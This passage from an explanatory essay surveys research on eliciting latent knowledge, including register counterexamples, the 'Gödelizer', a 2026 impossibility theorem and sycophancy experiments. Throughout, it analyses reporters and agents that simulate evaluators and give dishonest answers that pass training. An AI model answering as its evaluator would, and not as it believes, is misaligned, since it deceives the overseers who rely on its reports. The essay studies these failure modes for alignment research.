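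If the predictor doesn't represent the diamond's position once the screen is up, working it out from the plan might take a lot of computation, but then it is no longer obvious that the predictor knows the position. The screen example is therefore a good reason to want a better definition of knowledge, but it isn't a clear case of a predictor knowing something that its translator would need too much computation to report.

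### Limiting the questions

Hudson suggests that we could limit the reporter's length and running time by asking it only a fixed list of questions. To find a limit for one question, we keep breaking it into simpler questions until we reach facts that can be read straight from the predictor. We count reading those facts as adding no length or running time, then add up the lengths and running times of the programs that connect them to the original question.

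For example, suppose a predictor stores what is at each point in space, and we want to use it to find out whether the diamond is in the vault. Suppose one program finds the diamond (length 5, time 8), another finds the walls (length 4, time 16), and a third compares their positions (length 6, time 8). The total length is 15 and the total time is 32, whose base-2 logarithm is 5, so the answer has a score of at most 15 + 5 = 20. A cleverer program might score lower.

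We can do the same for each question on any finite list, but not for all questions at once, because there is always a more complex one to ask. In practice, the owner mostly wants to know whether the diamond is in the vault, and a few more questions might deal with the unusual cases. Hudson claims only that limiting the questions in this way could put an honest reporter on those questions within reach. We would still need another method to find it.

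Even so, this does little to help solve worst-case ELK. Christiano and colleagues had already considered training a reporter to answer only one fixed question, and the counterexample of an ever bigger predictor still applied. A limit for each predictor doesn't imply a single limit for all predictors, or that the resources needed for translation grow no faster than the predictor.

The method also depends on reaching facts we can read from the predictor. Hudson assumes that the reporter starts with at least as much readily available information as a human has, or can get it with little computation. But if the predictor's concepts are different enough from ours, finding even a diamond in its internal state could take more computation than any other step. The reporter could avoid that step by starting from the predicted footage and breaking down the question as a human would. It would then be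 a human simulator, which takes little computation but sometimes gives wrong answers.

### Cheap to run but hard to find

A translator can be short and fast without anyone being able to find it. Demski made this point about his own definition, and his encrypted book illustrates it. Suppose the book is encrypted with a 128-bit key. One program could try every key until the text makes sense, which is easy to write but takes up to 2^128 attempts. Another could have the right key built in, which makes it 128 bits longer but lets it decrypt the book at once. You could write this second program only if you knew the key, yet the two have almost the same L-score, because 128 extra bits of length count the same as multiplying the running time by 2^128.

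The scores are similar because K + log T is roughly the logarithm of the time it would take to find a program by trying them all. In Hudson's example, the program had length 6 and took 8 units of time. If we measure length in bits, there are 64 programs of that length, and running each for 8 steps takes 512 steps, or 2^9. For a translator of just 1,000 bits, the same search would take more than 2^1000 steps, which no computer could complete. The search would also be useless unless we could recognize the right translator.

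Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its loss. It can find a large predictor, which contains far more than 1,000 bits, without a blind search because it uses the loss to work out which small changes improve the forecasts. A long translator could be just as easy to find if its training gave equally good guidance. Christiano's hope that learning a predictor and its translator together is "not much harder" than learning the predictor alone depends on the quality of that guidance as well as on the translator's size. Gao and Hudson argue that the guidance would have to depend on the particular predictor, but their argument concerns the separate question of whether training can select the translator at all.

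Training an AI to understand something can cost more than training it only to predict. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the second would cost significantly more to train. If the only way to get a translator were to teach humans everything the predictor had learned, through something like ordinary science, the cost could easily exceed their limit.

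But we already have the predictor, so we don't have to rediscover what it knows. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe hand us the code and a computer that can run it. Working out the rules in that code ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code, they speculate, we might need only a few years to watch it run and find the parts that correspond to ordinary things. They don't regard this as a solution, because they want a procedure that would recognize the right correspondence for any predictor. But the example does show that the time it would take to build a predictor through science is a poor guide to the time it would take to translate one.

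A predictor might use a fact without ever representing it in a form that we could feasibly find. Cryptographers study a similar problem called obfuscation, in which a program is rewritten so that it still works but nobody can feasibly extract its secrets. A predictor that worked like this might have a translator that takes little compute to run, as Christiano's bound suggests, but is too hard to find. To turn this into an impossibility argument, someone would have to show that such a predictor can forecast well, that it clearly knows the fact in question, and that finding its translator takes far more compute than training the predictor did. Demski doesn't show this. He shows that ELK is intractable if translators can outgrow their predictors without limit, but gives no example of a predictor for which that happens.

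## Could a cheap translator exist that no training signal picks out?

Even if a short, fast translator exists, training still has to choose it over every other reporter that fits the labels. Leo Gao argued in March 2022 that a large class of methods, those that use no information about the predictor, can't do this reliably. Such a method chooses the same reporter for different predictors, and a reporter that translates one predictor may simulate the human on another.

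Rubi Hudson restated the argument that July by splitting training into two steps. Training first discards every reporter that contradicts the labels, then uses some rule, such as a penalty, to pick one of the rest. Hudson assumes that the predictor is already fixed and that the reporter has to answer only one question, "Is the diamond in the vault?" The human simulator always fits the labels, so whether training selects it depends on the rule.

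### Two registers

Two hypothetical predictors each have a state consisting of two registers, A and B, each holding 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Predictor 1 records whether the diamond is in the vault in A and whether the camera shows a diamond in B. Predictor 2 swaps the two registers. The predictors otherwise work the same way, and they make the same forecasts.

| Situation | Diamond in the vault? | Camera shows a diamond? | Predictor 1 (A, B) | Predictor 2 (A, B) | Used in training? |
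|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Yes |
| Crude theft | No | No | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Yes |
| Theft behind a screen | No | Yes | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | No |
| Someone covers the camera | Yes | No | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | No |

A reporter that reads register A (the A-reader) is a direct translator for predictor 1 and a human simulator for predictor 2. The reverse is true of the B-reader. The registers agree in every training case, so both reporters fit all the labels with either predictor.

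Training could also include a penalty that depends only on the reporter, such as one on its length or running time. If the A-reader has the lower penalty, training picks it for both predictors, and the owner of predictor 2 is told that her diamond is safe whenever the footage shows one. If the B-reader has the lower penalty, the same thing happens to the owner of predictor 1. If the penalties are equal, something else has to break the tie, and it can't match the register to the predictor unless it depends on the predictor.

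A reporter could also combine the registers. The labels determine its answers only for the states (1, 1) and (0, 0), so four rules fit: read A, read B, answer "yes" if both registers are 1, or answer "yes" if either is. In predictor 1, the state (1, 0) means that the diamond is there and someone has covered the camera. In predictor 2, it means that the diamond is gone and a screen is hiding the theft. Each rule gives the same answer to (1, 0) for both predictors, so any method that chooses the same reporter for both fails on at least one.

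The owner might accept the rule that requires both registers to be 1, because it never reports a fake as the real diamond. Its only mistake is a false alarm when someone covers the camera. That is still a failure under the worst-case standard, because the predictor represents the diamond as present and the reporter's answer is that it is absent. The rule also becomes less useful as predictors grow. If thousands of registers match the labels in training, a reporter that requires them all to be 1 will reject a good plan whenever any one of them is 0.

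The proof fails if training includes a case with a covered camera, which is easy to add because someone can walk into the vault and look. Once the owner labels that case "yes", the B-reader no longer fits predictor 1 and the A-reader no longer fits predictor 2. Only the reader of the correct register and the "either" rule still fit, and a simple preference for short reporters could then choose correctly for both predictors while depending only on the reporter. Gao's argument therefore works only for predictors that the labelled cases don't distinguish. The breaker can restore it by making the camera register store what the owner would conclude after making every check she can. This agrees with the truth in every case she can label correctly, including the covered camera.

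### Wouldn't a transplanted reporter produce nonsense?

A reader of Hudson's essay objected that a reporter trained on one predictor and attached to another would probably give incoherent output rather than turn into a human simulator.

Usually it wouldn't, because two separately trained networks are unlikely to store their information in the same places. If register A held the temperature in the vault, the A-reader's answers about the diamond would be useless and would contradict the labels, so training would discard the A-reader. But Gao concludes that no method of this kind works for every predictor. One pair of predictors is enough to establish that, and the two with swapped registers are such a pair.

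Hudson's own example is less convincing. Two predictors make the same forecast, but only one knows that there is a screen in front of the camera. Hudson points out that a direct translator for the ignorant predictor would be a human simulator for the other. This can happen without every reporter failing on one of them. Suppose the ignorant predictor stores the camera reading in both registers and the knowledgeable one is predictor 1. The A-reader correctly reports what each represents, so a method that always chose it would succeed on both. Swapping the registers removes this possibility.

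The objection is relevant to how often the problem would arise in practice, since troublesome pairs might be rare among the networks people actually train. Gao himself suggested a day later that ELK might be solvable in practice even if it is impossible in general.

### Penalties that use the predictor

Predictor 1 forecasts the next frame of footage by copying the value of B into it, while predictor 2 copies A. In each case, the other register affects only later footage, for example if the screen might rip. So we could penalize a reporter for reading whichever register the predictor copies into the next frame. This penalty selects the A-reader for predictor 1 and the B-reader for predictor 2, which is correct in both cases.

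That penalty doesn't solve ELK. The contest's list included a predictor that computes what a human will believe before it computes what is true. With that predictor, a penalty on reading whatever is computed last would favour the human's belief over the truth. But Gao's argument doesn't apply to the penalty, because the penalty depends on how the predictor computes its output.

The argument does rule out penalties on the reporter's length, its running time or any combination of the two, at least as complete solutions. Hudson thought it ruled out most of the proposals in the 2021 report and the contest results. Several of the other proposals use information about the predictor, but this doesn't always help. Sam Marks's continuity penalty, for example, compares the predictor's states, but flipping A changes the A-reader's answer exactly as much as flipping B changes the B-reader's, so the penalty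 can't distinguish the translator from the other reader.

The Alignment Research Center also considered the opposite approach of rewarding reporters whose answers vary. One version rewards answers that change when the predictor's state does, and it fails to separate the two readers for the same reason. Another rewards answers that are hard to predict, for example from the footage alone. With predictor 1, the footage is always enough to predict the B-reader's answer but not the A-reader's, so the reward goes to the A-reader, which is the direct translator. With predictor 2, the reward goes to the B-reader, which is the direct translator in that case.

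This version still fails, for a reason unrelated to Gao's argument. ARC described a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. It works out which situations a human would consider possible given the footage and how likely each one is, then uses the seed to pick one and answers as if it were real. If the chance that the footage hides a theft is one in ten, it will report a theft about one time in ten, whether or not there was one. Its answers are hard to predict and sensitive to the predictor's state, but they reveal nothing about the diamond. This reporter is also much simpler and faster than the direct translator if the human simulator is.

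Christiano and colleagues also propose penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. They expect a direct translator to work only with the predictor it was trained on, and a human simulator, which needs only the footage, to work with almost any. In the register example, both readers fit the labels with both predictors, so they get the same penalty. More generally, training could produce a human simulator with a defect that avoids the penalty by stopping it from working with any predictor but its own.

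Gao's argument also doesn't cover methods that train the predictor and reporter together, because it takes the predictor as given. One prize-winning proposal makes the predictor rely on the reporter's answers for its forecasts. If those answers contain only what a human would believe, the predictor loses information it needs when, for example, a screen rips. Training then favors changes to both models that keep that information. The contest also produced a counterexample to this family of methods, but showing that every such method must fail would require a different kind of argument.

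### Does it help if the translator is simple?

If we knew an upper limit on the translator's complexity, there would be only finitely many reporters to consider. Hudson describes how we might then find the translator by elimination. We would collect enough labels to exclude every reporter except the direct translator and the human simulator. Then we would give the human labellers more and more help, making their process more complex, until simulating that process exceeded the limit and only the direct translator remained.

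Hudson doubts that either step would work. Some reporters give the same answers as both the translator and the simulator after simple actions, but after complicated ones their answers match neither the predictor's latent knowledge nor what a human would think. Human labels can't rule out these reporters. An elaborate human procedure also isn't necessarily hard to simulate, because there may be a quicker way to compute the same answers.

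If the predictor already stores what the human would believe, a reporter can simulate the human by reading one register, no matter how complex the human's reasoning is. The writer c.trout, who approached ELK as a logic problem in November 2022, called such a reporter a second-hand simulator. We could penalize reporters for relying on a small part of the predictor, but the predictor's model of the human might be spread throughout its network. A reporter could also avoid the penalty by reading large parts of the network and ignoring them. C.trout didn't think this problem was fundamental, because not every predictor models humans, but a worst-case solution has to work for the predictors that do.

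### The best model humans could ever build

A builder might hope that much better labels would eliminate the simulator. In the discussion of the ELK prizes, one commenter suggested getting a reporter to generalize from less intelligent people's answers to more intelligent people's, and eventually to answer as someone far smarter than any human would. Other tricks use problems that are hard to solve but whose answers are easy to check, so that people can label cases they couldn't solve themselves.

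The reply was to imagine a Bayes net containing all the understanding of the world that anyone could extract using every trick of this kind. The bad reporter does inference in that net. The predictor's net came from a different process and still contains facts that the best human net lacks.

No training case can distinguish this reporter from a direct translator. People can label a case correctly only if they understand enough to reach the answer, and by assumption the net already contains that understanding. The reporter would catch the hundred camera flaws from the earlier example and any tampering that relied on physics humans could discover. It would fail only on tampering that relied on something the predictor had learned but humans never could, so nobody could label those cases correctly.

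*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (2022) treats the human simulator as one of a wider class of reporters that do their own reasoning instead of reading the predictor. A reporter that uses the best human model belongs to this class even though its concepts may be far better than ours. On this view, ELK aims to give the reporter a structure in which its answers come from the predictor.

The counterexample assumes that human understanding has a limit below the predictor's, which nobody has proved. Exact inference in a huge net can also be infeasible, so the reporter will make mistakes that a direct translator might avoid, and people might be able to construct cases that cause those mistakes. To turn this into a method, someone would have to find a way to produce such cases, with correct labels, at any level of difficulty. The counterexample also doesn't rule out penalties. A reporter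 that contains the best possible human model is very large, so a penalty on size would work against it unless the direct translator were even larger.

### Too many ways to read a predictor

C.trout's main argument concerns reporters that do translate. Such a reporter has a dictionary that links words like "diamond" to parts of the predictor, and it answers "yes" when a sentence is true according to that dictionary. Training searches for a dictionary that makes the sentences in the human labels true, but a logician would expect many dictionaries to do so.

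One might link "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs. This fits the labels if, in every training case, there happens to be an egg in the vault exactly when the diamond is there. C.trout accepts that more data will expose most such coincidences, since someone only has to remove the egg. But the larger the predictor is compared with the set of labels, the more alternatives there are likely to be. With two registers, four rules fit the labels. With n registers that all agree in training, there are 2^n possible states and the labels cover only two of them, so the number of rules that fit is

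2^(2^n − 2)

With three registers there are 64 such rules, and with ten there are 2^1022. Most of these rules are too complicated to count as dictionaries, and a complexity penalty would eliminate them.

The extra data and the penalty might both fail to rule out one alternative, a reporter that works out what the human would answer and then constructs a dictionary that makes that answer true. C.trout calls it a Gödelizer, after the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel proved, in his completeness theorem, that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is true under some interpretation. If a screen hides a theft, the Gödelizer works out that the owner would think her diamond was safe and finds things in the predictor's state that it can call "diamond" and "vault". It then reports that the diamond is in the vault, which is true in its private language.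 The instructions for doing this needn't get longer as the predictor grows.

Gödel's theorem doesn't quite prove that this reporter exists for every predictor. It guarantees an interpretation in some collection of objects, which may have to be infinite, whereas a predictor is finite and already built. Still, a large network offers a lot of material to work with. The Gödelizer also relies on changing its dictionary from one answer to the next. It would have much less freedom if training could force it to use a single dictionary for every question and situation, but c.trout expects this to be hard.

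Even if there are many wrong dictionaries, a penalty based on the predictor's structure might still pick out the right one. C.trout recommends using the structure this way. The proposal would train the reporter on answers from experts in mechanistic interpretability, who study what the individual parts of a network do, and would follow each part through training to see how it acquired its role. C.trout concedes that the reporter would copy any systematic mistakes the experts made.

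A predictor's structure alone may not determine what its parts represent. C.trout observes that a model of the solar system without labels could be mistaken for a model of an atom. The vault's predictor has some labels, because we know which of its inputs describe the plan and which of its outputs are footage. Those labels were enough to identify the camera register in the register example, but they may not be enough for every predictor. A method that uses only behaviour has less information, and the 2026 theorem about indistinguishable agents applies to such methods.

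## What does the 2026 impossibility theorem for ELK prove?

Friedl and colleagues formalize the worry about selection. They prove that even if every answer in training gets the right feedback, training may still produce an agent that answers as its evaluator would instead of honestly. The proof assumes that the training method does not favor any of the agents that do perfectly in training over the others, and how widely the theorem applies depends mostly on that assumption. The paper appeared as a preprint in June 2026. One name in the acknowledgements is removed for reviewers, which suggests that the paper was also under peer review.

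### A diagram of training

The paper has a single agent that both models the world and answers questions about it, whereas the vault has a predictor and a separate reporter. Friedl and colleagues describe the agent's situation with a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with three types of variable. Chance variables are facts about the world, decision variables are the agent's choices, and utility variables are its scores. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can see when it chooses. The diagram gives probabilities for everything except the decisions. A policy supplies those by specifying what the agent does for each thing it might see.

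In one of the paper's examples, the agent reads a snippet of code and answers whether it is correct. Whether the code is correct is a chance variable, Y, and the agent's answer is a decision, D. An engineer's verdict on the code is a third variable, E. The agent scores 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise.

A variable is observable if the developers can see its value, and latent if they can't. For example, an obvious bug is observable, while a flaw too subtle for any engineer to notice is latent.

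The mix of code can change too. Developers might train an agent on ordinary snippets, then use it on snippets from attackers who hide flaws. The paper treats each such change as a new "distribution" and defines an agent as a function that assigns a policy to each distribution. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy for each one gets the highest possible expected score.

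A training strategy consists of a score and an algorithm. The score can depend only on observable variables. The algorithm takes an initial agent and a dataset of scored answers, and outputs a new agent. The strategy solves ELK if the new agent is robustly capable and answers honestly, even about variables that are latent for the developers.

### Honest mistakes

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable given what it has seen. Suppose a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly report that a player is offside and he accepts their report, his call is honest but false. His call is also honest but false if he wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, ignores their accurate report, and disallows a good goal.

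Honesty therefore depends on how the agent thinks the world works, which the paper represents with a second diagram. Developers usually can't inspect that diagram, so they can't reward honesty directly. But if they reward true answers, an agent that wants the highest expected score will give the answer it thinks is most likely to be true, which is the honest answer even when the agent is mistaken.

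A capable enough agent's honest answers are true whenever its observations settle the question. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote this paper. They showed that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that scores close to the maximum across a wide range of changes to its environment must have a nearly accurate causal model. If the observations make the true answer certain, such a model gives that answer a probability close to 1, and the agent's best guess is right as long as this probability is above one half.

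Economists have long known how to reward people for revealing private information. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues explain why this doesn't solve ELK. An auction takes the bidders' goals as given and makes honesty serve those goals in that situation, which works only because the winner gets the object. Training has to shape an agent's goals so that it stays honest later, when no reward depends on its answers.

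### Two goals with the same score

The main theorem rests on Lemma 1, which is about training in general. Suppose two goals recommend the same policies throughout training but very different policies somewhere else. Then, if a training strategy may output any agent that is robustly capable in training, it may output one that pursues the wrong goal everywhere outside training.

The proof constructs such an agent:

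1. Take an agent with an accurate model of the world that pursues the wrong goal as well as possible in every distribution, including those outside training.
2. In training, the best policies for the wrong goal are also the best for the right one, so this agent gets the highest possible score.
3. The strategy may output any agent with that score, so it may output this one.
4. In some distribution outside training, every policy that is best for the wrong goal does very badly by the right one, so the agent does very badly there.

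When the lemma is applied to ELK, the right goal is to answer truthfully and the wrong goal is to answer as the evaluator would. Friedl and colleagues call an agent with the wrong goal an evaluation simulator. It is a human simulator, except that the evaluator needn't be human.

Here is how an honest agent and an evaluation simulator might answer in the code example, if both recognize every flaw:

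| Snippet | Is the code correct? | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent's answer | Evaluation simulator's answer | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | Yes | Correct | Correct | Correct | Yes |
| Obvious bug | No | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Yes |
| Hidden flaw | No | Correct | Incorrect | Correct | No |

Both agents score 1 on every snippet in training. If attackers later submit only code with hidden flaws, the honest agent is always right and the simulator is always wrong.

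The main result, Theorem 5.2, generalizes this example. If the evaluator never makes a mistake in training but makes some in at least one other distribution, and the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in training, then the strategy may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The lemma needs two goals, and the proof uses a score for truth and a score for agreeing with the evaluator. The same policies do best on both scores in training, because the evaluator's best guess there is always the truth. When the evaluator is wrong, a true answer gets 1 for truth and 0 for agreement, and the evaluator's answer gets the reverse.

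The proof treats truth as the goal of training, although developers actually score answers for agreement. This doesn't affect the mathematics, because the two are equivalent in training. But since the score is for agreement, the simulator is still doing exactly what earned it a perfect score, rather than exploiting a bug.

Friedl and colleagues also give the evaluator an accurate model of how the world works, so the evaluator errs only because it can't see everything. They admit that this is too optimistic about real evaluators. The simulator would still be a problem with more realistic evaluators.

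### When the evaluator makes mistakes

According to Theorem 5.1, a stronger conclusion holds if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict: every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator, and therefore dishonest.

The paper counts a mistake as learnable if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose an engineer misses a certain kind of flaw 40% of the time, and the agent can recognize the flaw but can't tell when she will miss it. The answer "incorrect" then matches her verdict 60% of the time, so the truth has the higher expected score. If she misses the flaw 60% of the time, "incorrect" has an expected score of 0.4 and "correct" has 0.6, so an agent that maximizes its score must give the false answer. Random labelling errors are harmless by this definition as long as the right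 label remains the most likely one.

The proof has two steps. First, a robustly capable agent gives the answer with the highest expected score, which is the evaluator's most likely verdict. Second, because the agent is capable, its best guess is the truth, so the answer it gives is not what it believes.

That second step needs more than the theorem's stated conditions. It relies on the earlier result that a capable agent's best guesses are correct. That result covers only agents that do well across a wide range of changes, and only questions that their observations settle. But the paper's definition of "robustly capable" requires only that the agent does as well as possible on the training distributions. Such an agent might share the engineer's blind spot and believe that the flawed code is fine, so its answer would be honest but false. The natural repair is to assume that the agent is capable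 over a wider range and can work out the truth, since those are the cases ELK is about.

"Every" in the theorem also applies to agents, not answers. The paper's definition requires an honest agent to be honest in every answer, so one predictable mistake by the evaluator can be enough to make every capable agent count as dishonest. The theorem gives no estimate of how many answers would be wrong. Taking labels only from the easy set is meant to avoid such mistakes, and Theorem 5.2 describes what can go wrong even with that precaution.

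### What "indifferent" means

The idea behind Theorem 5.2 appeared earlier in the essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, which describes a language model rewarded for true answers to questions whose answers the trainers know. This training equally rewards telling the truth and telling people what they think is true, so which one the model learns may be arbitrary.

The paper defines indifference slightly differently. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if it may output either, "for all the developers know". The algorithm is a function, so it gives one output for each combination of initial agent and dataset. "May" therefore describes the developers' ignorance, and the training needn't be random.

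With this definition, the conclusion is close to the assumption. If, for all the developers know, training could output any agent with a perfect score, then for all they know it could output the evaluation simulator, which has a perfect score. The mathematics is needed to show that the simulator has that score, which Christiano and colleagues had argued informally in 2021. The theorem adds a precise setting in which the argument is valid for any environment that meets the theorem's conditions, rather than for one story about a vault.

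The same reasoning shows that training may output an honest agent, since an honest agent with an accurate model also gets a perfect score. The theorem doesn't show that either outcome is more likely. A method could produce honest agents 999 times out of 1,000 and still be consistent with the theorem, if the developers can't rule out the remaining case. The odds matter a great deal to someone who wants to know whether ordinary training will work, but they matter less for worst-case ELK, where one failure story is enough and the theorem supplies one for an indifferent strategy.

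In the abstract, Friedl and colleagues describe the result more broadly, writing that no feedback-based strategy that "depends only on agent behaviour" is certain to produce an honest agent. But a strategy can depend only on behaviour without being indifferent. An ordinary training run uses only scored answers as data, yet the design of the network and the learning algorithm may strongly favour one agent over another with the same score. If the developers know which agent these favour, the strategy isn't indifferent and the theorem doesn't apply.

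A strategy can also be indifferent even if it uses more than behaviour. For example, the continuity penalty uses the predictor's internal states but can't distinguish the two reporters in the register example. The theorem's condition therefore describes what the paper proves more accurately than the abstract does.

### Do penalties break the tie?

If a penalty on the reporter scores the simulator and the honest agent differently, and the developers know that it does, the indifference disappears and the theorem no longer applies. The penalty may still favour the simulator, as a complexity penalty does when the predictor is big enough.

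So the theorem doesn't settle the dispute over penalties. Gao's argument covers only penalties that don't depend on the predictor, and the others have so far failed because of specific counterexamples. A builder can accept everything in the 2026 paper and still hope that a new penalty will work.

Developers might not need to add a penalty if networks already prefer simple rules and honesty is the simplest rule that fits the feedback. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reviews some evidence for this hope. Networks tend to fit simpler functions earlier in training, and a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can correct some of the weaker model's mistakes. But Harris and colleagues expect systematic errors to survive. A rule such as "agree with the user" is also simple, and it fits much of the feedback if the evaluators like agreement.

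They propose telling the model how good its evaluator is. In one experiment, a language model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward was 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and s for accepting it, where s measured how suggestible the evaluator was. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so accepting a wrong answer sometimes got a higher reward than rejecting it. Each prompt described this suggestibility. The researchers then tested the model with a description it had never seen in training, of an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all.

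The false-positive rate, which measures agreement with wrong answers, averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% when the prompts contained no description. In six of nine runs that differed only in their random seed, the model learned to follow the description. In the other three, it remained about as sycophantic as it had been before training. The result can therefore depend heavily on things the developers don't control, but this isn't a clear example of the theorem. The models in the three failed runs apparently never learned to use the description, so they probably weren't getting the best possible score in training either.

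The method deliberately trains an evaluation simulator, then asks it to simulate an evaluator who makes no mistakes. For sums, everyone knows what that evaluator would answer. In the vault example, the model might take "no mistakes" to mean the best judgement any human could reach, and would then still miss a theft that no human could detect. It might instead simulate an evaluator who knows everything the predictor knows. Both readings fit all the training data, so the original problem returns in how the model interprets "no mistakes".

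### Separating claims from facts

Another way to break the tie is to change what the training data represent, as Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) do in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Ward co-authored both this paper and the impossibility theorem.

Their proposed system would convert most ordinary text into records of who claimed what. "The diamond is safe" in a guard's report would become "the guard wrote that the diamond is safe". The system would also have to consider "the diamond is safe" as a possible explanation for what the guard wrote, and estimate how likely that explanation is. The owner could then ask either whether the diamond is safe or what a guard would write. Unlike a human simulator, an honest system can give different answers to these two questions.

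This works only if the system uses the statement "the diamond is safe" to represent the fact and not just what people believe. Bengio and colleagues expect it to do so because one fact can explain the claims of many different sources more compactly than treating each claim separately. They haven't proved this, and they describe it as a premise that needs empirical support. They also specify what the conversion of text must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

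A worst-case breaker would probably attack that premise. Suppose the facts in every case in the data match what a careful observer would infer. Then "a careful observer would think the diamond is safe" explains the reports of many sources about as well as "the diamond is safe" does. Direct measurements would help separate the two explanations, but only where people have a sensor that the tampering doesn't fool.

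Bengio and colleagues concede that their design doesn't fully resolve ELK, because the system's internal state might contain beliefs that the system can't express in words. Their safety argument doesn't need a full solution. They aim to show that a dangerous system would require a rare, coordinated pattern of errors that training wouldn't favour. This is a claim about probability, and the impossibility theorem doesn't contradict it.

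### Feedback from inside the system

Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could use interpretability methods to provide feedback. Their theorem gives no reason to expect this to fail, because the paper defines an agent purely by the policies it produces. An agent defined this way has no internal state that a penalty or test could be based on.

An internal test could still have a similar problem. Suppose developers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, to detect when the agent doesn't believe its own answer. If they reward the agent for satisfying the probe, the probe becomes part of the evaluator. It might be right throughout training but wrong elsewhere, and an agent that had learned to satisfy it would get the same score as an honest one. To guarantee honesty, developers would need a reason to trust the probe in cases they can't check, or some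 other way to select the honest agent.

A result from September 2026 does cover methods that inspect the model's internals. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study training in which an automatic verifier, such as a set of tests for code, rewards a model's responses. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response but also some incorrect ones. They prove that even a complete record of the training, including the model's parameters, gradients and responses and the verifier's verdicts, is not enough to tell which accepted responses are wrong, or even whether any are.

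The proof varies which responses are correct and keeps everything else the same. Suppose the verifier accepts responses A and B, but only one of them is correct. The verdicts are the same whichever one it is, so the record and every update to the model are the same too. A correction that makes B rarer removes errors if B is wrong, but removes correct responses if B is correct. Moya and colleagues conclude that no method that relies on the record alone can guarantee fewer errors without sacrificing correct responses. The result covers regularisers that depend only on the model and the verifier.

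Moya and colleagues keep the initial model fixed while they vary what is correct. That is reasonable for a guarantee that makes no assumptions about what the model already knows. But ELK assumes that the predictor does know, so its state is different when the diamond is gone. Changing the facts without changing the predictor's state removes the connection that a direct translator uses. So although the result appears to rule out reading the truth from a model's parameters, it doesn't do so for ELK.

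Moya and colleagues get around their own limit by auditing some accepted responses to check whether they are correct. In their experiments, a correction based on partial audits reduced accepted errors and increased the number of correct responses. The vault's owner can audit ordinary cases this way, but not a theft that no human can detect.

### Shared variables

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. This leaves out ontology mismatch. When ARC announced the 2021 report, it called learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge the omission, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in your model of the world.

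They also restrict the questions to the values of variables, so an owner could ask whether the diamond is in the vault but not what causes what. Theorem 5.1 also requires, following the work of Richens and Everitt, that the agent's answer can't affect its score by changing the world. Theorem 5.2 doesn't need this restriction.

Leaving out ontology mismatch doesn't weaken the theorem as an impossibility result, because a worst-case method has to guarantee honesty even for predictors that share our concepts. But it does mean the theorem can't support the claims that a translator might not exist or might need too much computation. With shared variables, there is always an honest answer, and the paper places no limit on the computation needed to find it.

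## Why did the attempt to refute ELK by iterating a solution fall short of a proof?

One way to prove that something is impossible is to assume it exists and derive a contradiction. In February 2022, Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors tried this with ELK. They supposed that someone had found a solution and argued that we could apply it repeatedly until it answered every question, however strange the situation. They found this hard to believe but didn't derive a contradiction, and they acknowledged that they had no formal impossibility result.

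Flint and his co-authors were responding to ARC's request for feedback on ontology identification, which means finding the parts of an AI system's model that correspond to human concepts. ARC considers this closely related to the core difficulty of ELK. Flint and his co-authors call a method an "automated ontology identifier" if it does this mechanically, without people studying the model piece by piece.

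### Two requirements

An identifier takes a predictor and some labelled cases, and outputs a reporter for a single yes-or-no question, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The labels all come from an easy set, and humans can always tell whether a case belongs to it. For the vault, the easy set might be all the plans that use only one actuator. The reporter has to meet two requirements:

- Safety: it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no".
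- Generalization: it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

A wrong "no" is allowed because the owner misses out on a good plan but keeps her diamond. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone. A reporter that memorizes the labels and answers "no" to everything else is safe, and one that answers at random will eventually say "yes" outside the easy set.

The safety requirement is stricter than honesty, because an honest reporter gives a false "yes" when the predictor is mistaken. Flint and his co-authors allow for this by letting the question include a condition, such as "If the predictor is accurate in this case, is the diamond in the vault?"

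### Useful computation

No identifier could work with every predictor. A predictor might, for example, be a giant lookup table that lists the footage for each plan and computes nothing about the diamond. So Flint and his co-authors require the identifier to succeed only if the predictor does "useful computation".

The definition of useful computation uses a trace, which contains the plan, the footage and every intermediate value from the predictor's run. The predictor does useful computation, relative to an easy set, if some simple function of the trace meets both requirements. One such function might average neurons 137 and 199 and answer "yes" if they were active at the end.

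In the other example, the predictor translates Hungarian essays into English, and the question is whether an essay is about astrology. The easy set contains only essays written with a child's vocabulary. An essay can be about astrology without using the word, but a good translator may have to work out the topic to choose the right English words. If so, some simple function of the predictor's trace might reveal the topic.

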